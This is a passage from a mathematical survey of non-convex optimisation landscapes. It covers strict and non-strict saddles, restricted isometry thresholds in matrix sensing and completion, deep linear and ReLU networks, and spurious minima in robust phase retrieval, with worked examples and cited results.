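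A third approach treats all the matrices UR as a single point of a quotient space. In the circle example, this space is the half-line of radii s ≥ 0, and the function on it is ¼(s² − 1)², which has a single minimum at s = 1, with second derivative 2. In general, the Hessian of ¼‖UUᵀ − M‖² at a solution has curvature at least λ_r in every direction perpendicular to the family of solutions, so the quotient function is strongly convex near its minimum.

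The quotient space is smooth where the columns of U are independent. At each saddle found above for an M of rank r, some column of U is zero after a rotation, so these saddles lie outside the smooth part, like the point s = 0 at the end of the half-line. The saddles are therefore easier to study in terms of U.

### Matrix sensing

In matrix sensing, M is unknown, and the data are m numbers bᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, M⟩. The matrices Aᵢ are known, and ⟨A, X⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Write

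q(X) = (1/m) Σ ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩²

for the average squared measurement of a matrix X. The objective is then f(U) = ½q(UUᵀ − M).

Recovery is possible only if the measurements respond to every low-rank matrix. The restricted isometry property makes this precise. It requires a constant δ_RIP < 1 such that

(1 − δ_RIP)‖X‖² ≤ q(X) ≤ (1 + δ_RIP)‖X‖²

for every matrix X of rank at most 2r. The rank is 2r because the error UUᵀ − M is a difference of two matrices of rank r. If the entries of the Aᵢ are independent standard Gaussians, a number of measurements proportional to dr/δ_RIP² is enough with high probability. This is the best possible dependence on d and r, since a d × d matrix of rank r has about dr degrees of freedom.

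Any δ_RIP below 1 makes M the only solution of rank r, but does not rule out spurious minima. Bhojanapalli, Neyshabur and Srebro (2016), in *Global Optimality of Local Search for Low Rank Matrix Recovery*, proved that there are none if δ_RIP < 1/5. Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems*, found a shorter proof that uses a single direction, the difference between U and the nearest solution:

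1. Let U*R be the solution nearest to U, and write Δ = U − U*R and E = UUᵀ − M.
2. Since M = (U − Δ)(U − Δ)ᵀ, multiplying out gives UΔᵀ + ΔUᵀ = E + ΔΔᵀ. The error at U + tΔ is therefore E + t(E + ΔΔᵀ) + t²ΔΔᵀ.
3. Put this into f and differentiate twice. The second derivative along Δ is q(ΔΔᵀ) − 3q(E) + 4⟨∇f(U), Δ⟩.
4. At a stationary point the last term is zero. A lemma about nearest solutions gives ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² ≤ 2‖E‖².
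5. By restricted isometry, the second derivative is at most 2(1 + δ_RIP)‖E‖² − 3(1 − δ_RIP)‖E‖² = −(1 − 5δ_RIP)‖E‖².

This is negative whenever δ_RIP < 1/5 and E is not zero, so every stationary point that does not solve the problem is a strict saddle. The fourth step requires Δ to be measured from the nearest solution. If x solves a rank-one problem, so does −x, and measuring from x to −x would give Δ = 2x although E = 0.

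The proof also covers points that are only nearly stationary. The same lemma gives ‖E‖² ≥ 0.82λ_r‖Δ‖². If δ_RIP = 1/10 and the gradient norm is at most ε, the curvature in the direction of Δ is at most −0.4λ_r + 4ε/‖Δ‖. The curvature is therefore below −0.2λ_r when such a point is more than 20ε/λ_r from the solutions. So for every ε > 0, the objective satisfies the strict-saddle conditions with τ = ε, γ = 0.2λ_r and a radius of 20ε/λ_r.

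Ge, Jin and Zheng handle rectangular matrices by stacking U on top of V and treating the result as a symmetric problem. This doubles the isometry constant, so they assume δ_RIP = 1/20 instead of 1/10.

Noise in the measurements shifts the minima slightly. If the noise in each bᵢ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and δ_RIP < 1/10, Bhojanapalli and colleagues show that, with high probability, the error ‖UUᵀ − M‖ is at most 20σ√(log d / m) at every local minimum.

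They also ran gradient descent on 100 × 100 matrices of rank 1 to 20, with 20 runs per setting. Recovery began to succeed at about m = 2dr measurements, which is 2,000 for a rank-10 matrix with 10,000 entries. Random starts did as well as starts computed from a singular value decomposition, which is consistent with the theorem.

The argument extends to losses that are not quadratic, but under a strict condition. O'Neill and Wright use a theorem for functions whose curvature along low-rank directions lies between a and b. The ratio (b − a)/(b + a) corresponds to δ_RIP in matrix sensing. If all r non-zero singular values of the solution are equal, the theorem requires this ratio to be at most 1/(100√r), which is 0.005 for r = 4. The theorem covers all three regions and includes the regularity condition around the solutions.

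### The threshold of one half

The value 1/5 is not the true limit. The bound ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² ≤ 2‖E‖² is tight, for example, when a rank-one candidate x is perpendicular to the solution z and has the same length, but such a point need not be stationary. *How Much Restricted Isometry is Needed In Nonconvex Matrix Recovery?* (2018) therefore used convex optimisation problems to search numerically for the smallest δ_RIP that allows a point with zero gradient, no negative curvature and non-zero error, and conjectured that it is ½. *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima* (2019) proved this for rank-one solutions.

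A case with two variables shows what happens at the limit. Let M have a single non-zero entry, M₁₁ = 1, and take three measurements for which

q(X) = X₁₁² + X₁₁X₂₂ + X₂₂² + 3X₁₂².

This q satisfies restricted isometry with δ_RIP = ½ exactly. For x = (u, v), the objective is

f = ½[(u² − 1)² − v² + v⁴ + 4u²v²].

The global minima of f are (±1, 0), where f = 0. At (0, 1/√2) the gradient is also zero, the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 2, and f = 0.375. This point is a non-strict saddle, since f falls by about 1.5u⁴ along the curve v² = ½ − 2u². The strict-saddle property therefore fails at δ_RIP = ½. If the coefficient 3 rises to 3 + 2c for a small c > 0, then δ_RIP rises to ½ + c, the zero eigenvalue becomes c, and the point becomes a spurious local minimum.

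### More columns than the solution needs

In practice, the rank r* of M is often unknown, and people choose a larger r to be safe. Zhang (2021), in *Sharp Global Guarantees for Nonconvex Low-Rank Matrix Recovery in the Overparameterized Regime*, proved that there are no spurious minima if

δ_RIP < 1/(1 + √(r*/r)),

and that counterexamples exist once δ_RIP reaches 1/(1 + 1/√(r − r* + 1)). The two values are both ½ when r = r*, so the threshold of one half holds for every rank. They also agree when r* = 1.

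| True rank r* | Search rank r | No spurious minima below | Counterexamples from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Extra columns in U allow a larger δ_RIP, but they also let the error UUᵀ − M have rank up to r + r*. The isometry then has to hold for matrices of higher rank, which takes more measurements.

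Gradient descent also converges more slowly near the solution when U has more columns than it needs. Take M = diag(1, 0) and U = diag(1, t). Then ¼‖UUᵀ − M‖² = t⁴/4, which has zero curvature at the solution, even though changing t does not rotate U. The regularity condition fails as well. With step size 0.1, gradient descent needs about 50,000 steps to bring t from 1 to 0.01, whereas on t²/2 it needs 44. The strict-saddle bound of Bhojanapalli and colleagues puts the lowest curvature at a saddle at −0.8λ_r or below, which does not guarantee negative curvature when λ_r = 0, as it is here.

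Known guarantees are weaker for noisy data with a penalty on the sum of the singular values. *Sharp Restricted Isometry Thresholds for Global Minima of Rank-Restricted Matrix LASSO* (2026) reports that the known conditions for excluding spurious second-order points are strong and become stricter as the search rank grows. According to the paper, many people believe that such points exist and that local methods reach the global minimum anyway, but nobody has proved this. The paper's theorem has a threshold that does not depend on the search rank, but it covers only the accuracy of the global minimum, not whether a local method finds it.

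### Matrix completion

In matrix completion, the data are some of the entries of M, such as the ratings people have given to films. Each measurement matrix Aᵢ then has a single non-zero entry, and restricted isometry fails because every measurement of X is zero if X has only one non-zero entry and that entry is not observed.

The theory therefore assumes that M is incoherent, meaning that its content is spread over many rows and columns. For M = zzᵀ with ‖z‖ = 1, no coordinate of z may exceed μ/√d in absolute value, where μ is a modest constant. For higher rank, a similar limit applies to the rows of the eigenvector matrix.

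An incoherent M is not enough, because U can still wander into regions where UUᵀ has a few very large entries, and there the observed entries say little about the real error. Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, added a penalty on large rows of U and proved that the objective for symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues has no spurious minima. The penalty is

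Q(U) = c Σ max(0, ‖Uᵢ‖ − a)⁴,

where Uᵢ is the i-th row and a² is of order μrλ₁/d. It is zero for well-spread matrices, including all the solutions if a is large enough, and the fourth power keeps the second derivatives continuous.

Ge, Jin and Zheng later applied their argument with Δ to this problem. They first show that the penalty keeps every row small wherever the gradient is tiny. Among matrices with small rows, q behaves almost as it does under restricted isometry, so q(ΔΔᵀ) − 3q(E) is clearly negative away from the solutions. They then show that the penalty adds too little to the second derivative to cancel this.

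The rank-one case shows why the landscape stays benign when entries are missing. With all entries observed, the stationary points are eigenvectors, but with missing entries no such formula exists. Ma therefore gives a proof for M = zzᵀ that starts from a local minimum x of ¼‖xxᵀ − zzᵀ‖² and never solves for the stationary points.

1. The gradient has no component along x, which gives (xᵀz)² = ‖x‖⁴.
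2. The curvature along z is not negative, which gives ‖x‖² + 2(xᵀz)² ≥ 1. Since (xᵀz)² ≤ ‖x‖², it follows that ‖x‖² ≥ ⅓.
3. The gradient has no component along z, which gives xᵀz(1 − ‖x‖²) = 0. The first two steps make xᵀz non-zero, so ‖x‖ = 1 and x = ±z.

Each step uses a sum over the entries of the matrix. If the data contain each entry with probability p, the sum over the observed entries is close to p times the full sum for all well-spread x, so each step still holds with a small error. If the error in these sums is ε, every local minimum among the well-spread vectors is within a distance of order √ε of z or −z.

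For the general symmetric problem, Ge, Jin and Zheng need a sampling probability of order

p = μ³r⁴κ⁴ log d / d.

If μ, r and κ stay fixed, the number of observed entries is of order d log d out of d². This is the best possible dependence on d, since with fewer entries some rows would by chance have no observed entries. The dependence on r and κ is much worse. For r = κ = 10 and μ = 1, the formula gives a sampling probability below 1 only when d exceeds about two billion, ignoring constants. For rectangular matrices, the powers of μ, r and κ rise to 4, 6 and 6.

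Ge, Jin and Zheng also treat robust PCA, in which a few entries of the data matrix are badly wrong. Their objective is minimised over the sparse correction S for each U, and the result is not twice differentiable. They therefore fix S at its best value for the current U, which gives a smooth function that is never below the true objective and equals it at U. If this function curves downward along some direction from a stationary point U, the true objective must also fall along that direction.

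### Low-tubal-rank tensors

In September 2026, Agyei-Kodie and colleagues extended the argument to three-way arrays of size n₁ × n₂ × n₃, such as a stack of images. A Fourier transform along the third dimension turns the array into n₃ matrices, one for each frequency. The tubal rank r is the largest rank among these matrices. The t-product of two arrays multiplies their matrices frequency by frequency.

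If each measurement involved only one frequency, the problem would split into n₃ separate matrix problems. General measurements mix the frequencies, so the matrix theorems do not apply directly. Agyei-Kodie and colleagues factorise the array into 𝒰 and 𝒱, add the same balancing penalty as for rectangular matrices, and assume restricted isometry for arrays of tubal rank up to 2r. If δ_RIP < 1/5, every local minimum is global, and at any other stationary point

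λ_min ≤ −(1 − 5δ_RIP)·D²/(8r),

where D is the distance to the set of solutions. With δ_RIP = 0.1, r = 2 and D = 1, the lowest curvature is −0.031 or below.

The proof follows the steps for matrices. The second derivative along the difference to the nearest solution is at most −(1 − 5δ_RIP)/4 times the squared error of the stacked problem. That squared error is at least D⁴/(2r), and dividing by D² gives the bound. For n₃ = 1 the array is a rectangular matrix, so the theorem improves Ge, Jin and Zheng's constant from 1/20 to 1/5.

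The bound weakens as D shrinks, and whether this can be avoided depends on the rank of the matrix at each frequency. If all these matrices have rank r, the negative curvature stays above a fixed size, as in the matrix case. If one has a lower rank, the factors have unnecessary columns at that frequency, even though r is the tubal rank. These columns create flat directions, like t in the diag(1, t) example, along which f grows like t⁴ and the gradient like t³.

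Suppose δ_RIP = 0.1, r = 2 and the gradient norm is at most 10⁻⁶. If the smallest singular value at any frequency is 1, the theorem for equal ranks guarantees that every point without clear negative curvature is within 0.00004 of a solution. The general theorem guarantees only that such a point is within 0.06. Agyei-Kodie and colleagues prove that the radius in the general theorem cannot shrink faster than the cube root of the gradient threshold when the curvature threshold stays fixed.

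They also ran gradient descent from 100 random starts on a 6 × 6 × 3 array of tubal rank one, with 70 Gaussian measurements of its 108 entries. All 100 runs recovered the array to about machine precision.

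## Where the conditions fail

### A third factor

In the two-factor matrix problems, a stationary point that misses part of the solution has clear negative curvature. A third factor can remove it. The smallest two-factor problem asks for two numbers whose product is 1:

f₂ = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

At (0, 0) the gradient is zero. The Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and −1 off it, so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and the origin is a strict saddle. With three numbers the function is

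f₃ = ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² = ½ − w₁w₂w₃ + ½(w₁w₂w₃)².

The lowest-order non-constant term now has degree three, so every second derivative at the origin is zero. The origin is still a saddle, because f₃ falls along (1, 1, 1) and rises along (−1, −1, −1), but not a strict one. None of the three strict-saddle conditions holds there.

The points (a, 0, 0) are also stationary, and the Hessian there has eigenvalues a, −a and 0. Each is a strict saddle when a ≠ 0, but the negative curvature shrinks to zero as a approaches 0, so no single γ > 0 satisfies the condition at all of them.

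Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 takes 43 steps on f₂ and about 985 on f₃ to bring all the factors from 0.01 to 0.5. Near the origin, their common value t grows exponentially on f₂, as at any strict saddle, while each step on f₃ adds only about 0.1t². Starting ten times closer to the origin adds only 24 steps on f₂ but multiplies the number on f₃ by about ten. The slowdown grows with the number of factors, and with ten factors that all start at 0.1, gradient descent needs about 125 million steps.

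### Deep linear networks

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies by a matrix of weights, so the output for an input x is W_H⋯W₁x. Such a network can compute nothing but linear maps, but its training loss

‖W_H⋯W₁X − Y‖²

is non-convex in the weights. The columns of X are the training inputs and those of Y the desired outputs. With three layers of one weight each and X = Y = 1, the loss is 2f₃.

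Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that every local minimum of the squared loss of a deep linear network is global and every other stationary point is a saddle. The theorem assumes that the input has at least as many coordinates as the output, and that the data meet rank and eigenvalue conditions, which typical data do. If the network has two weight matrices, every saddle is strict. With three or more, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue at some saddles, and Kawaguchi left open how to deal with these saddles efficiently.

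*The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) determines which saddles are strict. At every stationary point, the network computes the best linear prediction restricted to some set of r components of the data. Each component i in the set lowers the loss by a fixed gain gᵢ, so the loss is ‖Y‖² minus the sum of these gains. The point is a strict saddle if the set is not the r components with the largest gains. It is a global minimum if the set is those r components and r is the highest rank that the layers allow.

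The remaining case is a network that has learned the r best components and could still learn more. The network can add a component only if every layer carries it. A second-order change in the loss comes from changing two matrices at once, so adding the component can lower the loss at second order only if all the other matrices can already carry it.

To test this for two layers i > j, Achour and colleagues compute the ranks of two products:

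- W_{i−1}⋯W_{j+1}, the matrices between the two layers
- W_{j−1}⋯W₁XYᵀW_H⋯W_{i+1}, the matrices outside them, joined through the data

An empty product counts as the identity. Both ranks are always at least r. The saddle is strict if both exceed r for some pair of layers, and non-strict if at least one equals r for every pair.

For f₃, the network has learned nothing at (a, 0, 0), so r = 0. Changing w₂ and w₃ together can lower the loss there because w₁ = a is already nonzero. At the origin, changing any two weights leaves the third at zero, so the loss stays the same.

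The loss at a non-strict saddle is ‖Y‖² minus the sum of the r largest gains, for some r below the maximum rank. For example, if ‖Y‖² = 10, the gains are 5, 3 and 1, and no layer is narrower than three, the loss at a non-strict saddle is 10, 5 or 2, and the global minimum is 1. Strict saddles exist at the same three losses, but Achour and colleagues expect non-strict saddles to be much rarer because they have to satisfy a rank condition for every pair of layers.

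They also trained a five-layer linear network with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size of each weight. Each run started near a saddle, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm. Adam quickly left the strict saddles, but near the non-strict ones the loss usually stayed on a plateau for many epochs. Someone who stopped training there could not tell the plateau from a global minimum.

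The effect of non-strict saddles on gradient descent depends on the network's width. Achour and colleagues cite Shamir's proof that gradient descent from standard random starts can take exponential time when every layer has width one. They also cite a proof that gradient descent reaches a global minimum in polynomial time when the layers are wide enough, and they show that those runs meet no non-strict saddle.

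### Which non-strict saddles trap gradient flow

Non-strict saddles differ in how many starting points they attract. The saddle of x³ − y³, the function from the beginning of the report, attracts a whole quadrant. If gradient flow starts with x > 0 and y < 0, both coordinates converge to zero.

The saddle of f₃ at the origin does not trap a region of this kind. Under gradient flow, the squares of all three weights change at the same rate, 2p(1 − p), where p = w₁w₂w₃, so the differences w₁² − w₂² and w₂² − w₃² stay constant. A run that converges to the origin must therefore start with all three weights equal in absolute value, and such points form only four lines in space. The other unwanted stationary points are strict saddles, so gradient flow reaches a global minimum of f₃ from almost every starting point.

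*Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg, 2025) gives a criterion that separates these two examples. It uses the values on the unit sphere of P, the lowest-order part of the function at the saddle, which is −w₁w₂w₃ for f₃. Near the saddle, the direction from the saddle to the current point approximately follows gradient flow on P over this sphere. A run can therefore be drawn towards the saddle if P has a local minimum on the sphere with a non-negative value.

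On the unit circle, x³ − y³ has a local minimum in the direction (1, −1)/√2, with value 0.71. On the unit sphere, −w₁w₂w₃ has ten stationary directions where the function is zero or positive. Each has negative curvature along the sphere, so the run turns away from them towards directions in which the function falls.

A saddle is "weakly strict" if every stationary direction where P is not negative has negative curvature along the sphere. If these stationary directions are also isolated, the theorem shows that gradient flow converges to the saddle only from a set of starting points of measure zero. The zero point of a deep linear network is weakly strict whenever XYᵀ ≠ 0. But in networks with wider layers, rotations between the layers turn stationary directions into continuous families, so the theorem does not apply. The paper conjectures that the isolation condition is unnecessary.

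None of this bounds how long training stays near the saddle. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, links non-strict saddles to plateaus that can make people stop training too early. Some studies also report that training converges to a saddle, as in the two-weight network of Ziyin and colleagues. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) cites two further studies in which SGD ended at non-strict saddles in practice.

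For networks with smooth nonlinearities, *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) derives the length of the first plateau in training. As with the delays for f₂ and f₃, this length is either logarithmic or a power law in the size of the initial weights. It depends on the number of layers that suppress the signal, which can be smaller than the total depth. Similarly, if w₃ starts at 1 in f₃ and only w₁ and w₂ start small, f₃ behaves like f₂ and the delay is logarithmic.

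### Weight decay replaces the saddle with a minimum

Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) classifies all stationary points when a product of L matrices approximates a target Y under such a penalty. For L = 2, earlier work had shown that every stationary point is a global minimum or a strict saddle. For L ≥ 3, the penalty creates spurious minima.

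Three numbers are enough to see why. Take

(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² + λ(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²).

The product term has no curvature at the origin, and the penalty adds curvature 2λ in every direction, so the origin changes from a non-strict saddle to a local minimum. At every other stationary point, the three weights have the same absolute value t, with t − t⁴ = λ. The largest value of t − t⁴ is 0.472, so there are two positive solutions for t when λ is below 0.472 and none when it is above.

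| Penalty λ | The origin | Smaller solution t | Larger solution t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.397 | Spurious minimum | Strict saddle | Global minimum |
| Between 0.397 and 0.472 | Global minimum | Strict saddle | Spurious minimum |
| Exactly 0.472 | Global minimum | Non-strict saddle | The same point |
| Above 0.472 | Global minimum | None | None |

A small penalty traps runs only in a small region around zero. With λ = 0.01, the strict saddle on the way out from zero is at t ≈ 0.01, so runs with equal positive weights get stuck at zero only if they start below that value.

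The general theorem follows the same pattern for each singular value of Y. Non-strict saddles exist only if the product of the penalty weights equals one of finitely many values, which depend on L and the singular values. For any other penalty, every stationary point is a local minimum or a strict saddle. Gradient descent can still end in a spurious minimum.

*On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) shows that when the penalties in this problem are equal, all global minima have the same product matrix for almost every target. Above a critical penalty, this product is zero. For the three-number example, the paper's formula gives a critical penalty of 0.397, the value in the table.

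### Spurious minima in ReLU networks

Most practical networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, often the ReLU, max(0, z). Kawaguchi extended the theorem on linear networks to ReLU networks by assuming that the input and weights do not affect which paths through the network are active. In real ReLU networks they do, and the theorem's conclusion can fail even with a single layer of neurons.

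Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied networks that add up ReLU neurons:

x ↦ max(0, w₁ᵀx) + … + max(0, wₙᵀx).

A fixed "teacher" network of k neurons with orthonormal weight vectors produces the target outputs. A "student" network of n neurons learns to match them on standard Gaussian inputs by minimising the expected squared error. If n ≥ k, the student can copy the teacher exactly and reach zero error.

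For every k from 6 to 20, they proved that the objective with n = k has spurious local minima. Nobody knows a formula for these points, so the proof uses a computer in three steps:

1. Run gradient descent until the gradient is almost zero and the error is still well above zero.
2. With exact arithmetic, bound the gradient norm from above, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue from below and the third derivatives from above.
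3. If the gradient is small enough relative to the other two bounds, the objective on a tiny sphere around the point is higher than at the point itself. The lowest point in the ball is then inside it and is a local minimum.

For k = 6, a local minimum with error at least 0.025 lies within about 10⁻⁷ of the point that gradient descent found. The Hessian there has only positive eigenvalues, so the function curves upward in every direction and methods that escape saddles do not help.

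At this minimum, five of the six student neurons each nearly match a different teacher neuron. The sixth points roughly away from the remaining teacher neuron. Since max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z), a neuron pointing the opposite way can partly replace the correct one if the others supply some of the linear part z, and the other five neurons lean towards the remaining teacher neuron.

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from standard random starting points 1,000 times for each pair of sizes. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a verified spurious minimum.

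| Teacher neurons k | Student with k neurons | Student with k + 1 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | None found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With two or more extra neurons, the experiments found no spurious minima at any size up to n = 20. One extra neuron helps less and less as k grows, so the experiments do not show how many are enough for large networks. The spurious minima also persist when the input has more than k dimensions, and they occur for almost all randomly chosen teachers when the input dimension is large.

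Huang and colleagues later sorted the minima of high-dimensional networks of this kind into families by how many student neurons point away from teacher neurons. Each family has its own level of error.

Extra neurons do not always remove spurious minima. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) gives a teacher with three neurons in the plane, at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°, for which the loss has a spurious minimum at every student width n ≥ 3. The construction starts from a minimum with three neurons and splits one of them into several that point the same way and share its weight. A curvature condition on the remaining error ensures that the result is still a local minimum. The paper's remedy is a skip connection, a direct path from the input to the output that bypasses the neurons.

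There are positive results for very small networks. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves that, in the region of weights it covers, every stationary point that is not a global minimum is a strict saddle. Gradient flow converges to these saddles only from a set of starting points of measure zero.

### Network models with a benign landscape

Several models related to neural networks do have the property, and they tend to have only two trainable factors.

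Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States*, consider a system with a hidden state that evolves linearly with random noise, such as a vehicle whose position is known only through imperfect sensors. Their model predicts the next few outputs as G₂G₁z, where z is a window of past inputs and outputs, and G₁ and G₂ are weight matrices. If the window and the training sequence are long enough, with high probability every local minimum of the squared error is global and every saddle is strict.

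At the global minimum, the hidden layer G₁z approximates the Kalman filter, the best linear estimate of the hidden state, up to an invertible linear change of coordinates. In simulations on a random system with four state variables, the two matched with a mean R² of 0.999 when the model predicted one step ahead.

The theorem does not quite prove that training succeeds, because the statistical analysis limits the size of G₁ and G₂, while the usual convergence guarantees for gradient descent cover unconstrained problems. Sattar and colleagues do not close this gap, and they used Adam with weight decay in their experiments.

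The unconstrained-features model is a simplified model of the last layer of a deep classifier, which multiplies a vector of features by a weight matrix W. The earlier layers of a real classifier compute these features, but in the model they are free variables H. The loss therefore depends on the product WH plus a bias term, with a penalty on the size of the variables.

*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) proved that every stationary point of the unconstrained features model is a global minimum or a strict saddle under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) proved the same for squared error without the bias term, for any number of features. *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d=K* (2024) covers both losses when there are as many features as classes.

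These theorems help explain neural collapse, the observation that late in training the features of all examples in a class become nearly identical. They are much less informative about training a whole network, because real features depend on the weights of many layers, and a model that leaves out those layers cannot contain the non-strict saddles that depth creates.

### Kinks and active strict saddles

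The three conditions require second derivatives, which do not exist at a kink such as the one in |x|. One could simply call a stationary point a strict saddle if the function falls quadratically in some direction. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2019), in *Proximal methods avoid active strict saddles of weakly convex functions*, show that this is not enough, with the function

(|x| + |y|)² − 2x² = y² + 2|x||y| − x².

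At the origin the gradient is zero, and along the x-axis the function equals −x². But near the y-axis, the term 2|x||y| pushes x towards zero from both sides. A run that reaches the y-axis stays on it and descends to the origin, because the function there is y². This happens from every start within 22.5° of the y-axis, which is a quarter of all directions.

In contrast, the kink in |x| − y² quickly brings x to zero, and the iterates then move away from the origin along the y-axis. Only starting points on the x-axis lead to the origin.

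The two examples differ in their slope near the kink. The slope of |x| − y² is at least 1 everywhere off the y-axis. In the other example, the slope shrinks to zero near the origin, so the push towards the y-axis weakens at the same rate as the force that would carry the run away from the origin.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy define an active strict saddle as a stationary point that lies on a smooth surface, the active manifold, with three properties:

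- The function is smooth along the surface.
- Off the surface, close to the point, the slope stays above a fixed positive number.
- Along the surface, the function has negative curvature in some direction at the point.

For |x| − y², the surface is the y-axis, and the curvature along it is −2. For a smooth function, the surface is the whole space, and the definition becomes the usual strict-saddle definition.

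These theorems cover weakly convex functions, which become convex when a large enough multiple of ‖x‖² is added. The algorithms are the proximal point method and two variants that replace the function with a simpler model at each step. Near an active strict saddle, each step lands exactly on the surface, so the method behaves like a smooth map and the centre-stable manifold theorem applies. From a random start, slightly damped versions of two of these methods almost surely do not converge to an active strict saddle. For the third, the proof works only near the saddle.

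As with Morse functions, adding almost any linear term to a weakly convex function defined by polynomial inequalities gives a function whose only stationary points are local minima and active strict saddles. Particular problems can still fail this condition. In Murty and Kabadi's copositivity problem, for example, the origin never has an active manifold.

Earlier results for noisy gradients required unit excitation, and some also tilted the objective. *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness* proves, without unit excitation or tilting, that a stochastic proximal method with a random start avoids active strict saddles.

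### A benign expected loss with spurious minima in the sample

The expected loss over all possible data is usually easier to analyse than the average loss over a sample. Proofs for smooth problems therefore often start with the expected loss and then extend the result to the sample, as in dictionary learning. Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026), in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*, prove that this extension can fail for functions with kinks.

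Their example is robust phase retrieval. The task is the same as in smooth phase retrieval, but the objective uses absolute errors instead of squared ones:

Fₙ(x) = (1/n) Σ |(aᵢᵀx)² − (aᵢᵀx*)²|.

Here x* is the unknown signal, of length 1, and the aᵢ are random Gaussian vectors in d dimensions. The expected loss F has a benign landscape. Its global minima are ±x*, and it has a local maximum at 0. The only other stationary points form a sphere of radius 0.44 around 0 in the hyperplane perpendicular to x*, where the curvature along x* is about −1.57.

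If n ≥ 2d, then almost surely every stationary point of the sample version Fₙ is a local minimum or an active strict saddle, but some of the minima can be spurious. For every fixed d ≥ 4, the probability that Fₙ has a spurious minimum has a lower limit of at least 0.136 as n grows, so this probability does not tend to zero with more data.

Wang and colleagues explain the cause with a function of one variable:

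−t² + c|t|,

where c is the average of n independent standard Gaussian numbers. The expected value of c is zero, so the expected function is −t², which has a maximum at 0. In a sample, c is positive with probability ½. The function then rises on both sides of 0 until |t| = c/2, which makes 0 a local minimum. For small t, any positive multiple of |t| exceeds t².

The typical size of c is 1/√n. When n = 100, a typical c is 0.1, and the bowl extends 0.05 to each side and is 0.0025 deep. When n = 10,000, a typical c is 0.01, and the bowl extends 0.005 to each side and is 0.000025 deep. The bowl becomes narrower and shallower with more data, but the probability that it exists stays at ½.

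In robust phase retrieval, each measurement contributes a kink where (aᵢᵀx)² = (aᵢᵀx*)², and a spurious minimum can form where d of these kinks meet. A rough count gives the number near the sphere of saddles:

1. There are on the order of nᵈ ways to choose d of the n measurements.
2. The kinks can hold a point in place only if the slopes of all the other measurements nearly cancel. Their sum has random size of order √n in each of d directions, and the kinks can balance only a sum of bounded size. The probability of this is of order n^(−d/2).
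3. The point must lie within about 1/√n of the sphere. This restricts both its distance from the origin and its component along x*, which adds a factor of 1/n.

The expected number of spurious minima is therefore at least of order n^(d/2 − 1), which is n for d = 4 and n⁴ for d = 10. A few samples containing all the minima could produce this average, so Wang and colleagues also bound the average of the squared count. This second bound shows that the minima are spread over enough samples to give the 0.136.

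They tried to prove the opposite, failed, and then conjectured the result. They proved it in 2026 with the help of ChatGPT, which suggested counting minima close to the sphere.

In experiments with d = 4 and 12 to 64 measurements, more than half of the random samples had a spurious minimum at every sample size tested. However, such minima rarely kept an algorithm from recovering the signal. With d = 100, Wang and colleagues started a noisy subgradient method, the counterpart of SGD for functions with kinks, near the sphere of saddles. It usually succeeded when there were more than about four measurements per dimension.

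### Why smooth losses transfer

For smooth losses, Mei and colleagues and others proved that, with enough data, both the gradient and the Hessian of the sample average are close to those of the expected loss at every point of a bounded region. The strict-saddle conditions then carry over with smaller constants. Suppose the gradients differ by at most τ/2 and the Hessians by at most half the smaller of α and γ:

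- Where the expected loss has a gradient norm of at least τ, the sample loss has one of at least τ/2.
- Where the expected loss has a curvature of −γ or lower, the sample loss has one of −γ/2 or lower.
- In a bowl where the expected loss is α-strongly convex, the sample loss is α/2-strongly convex. It therefore has at most one minimum there, and exactly one if the gradient error is also below 2αδ.

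No new minimum can appear outside the bowls, but the minima in different bowls may differ slightly in value, as in dictionary learning, unless a symmetry makes the values equal.

In the one-variable example, the gradients converge because the slope of −t² + c|t| differs from −2t by only c, which shrinks as the sample grows. The second derivative causes the failure, because the slope jumps from −c to c at 0 however small c is.

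Replacing |t| with √(t² + s²) rounds off the kink and removes the problem. The curvature at 0 becomes c/s − 2, which for s = 0.1 is negative once c falls below 0.2, so for large samples 0 is almost always a maximum again. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that a smoothed version of robust phase retrieval, with a small fixed amount of smoothing, has a benign landscape on the sample as well.

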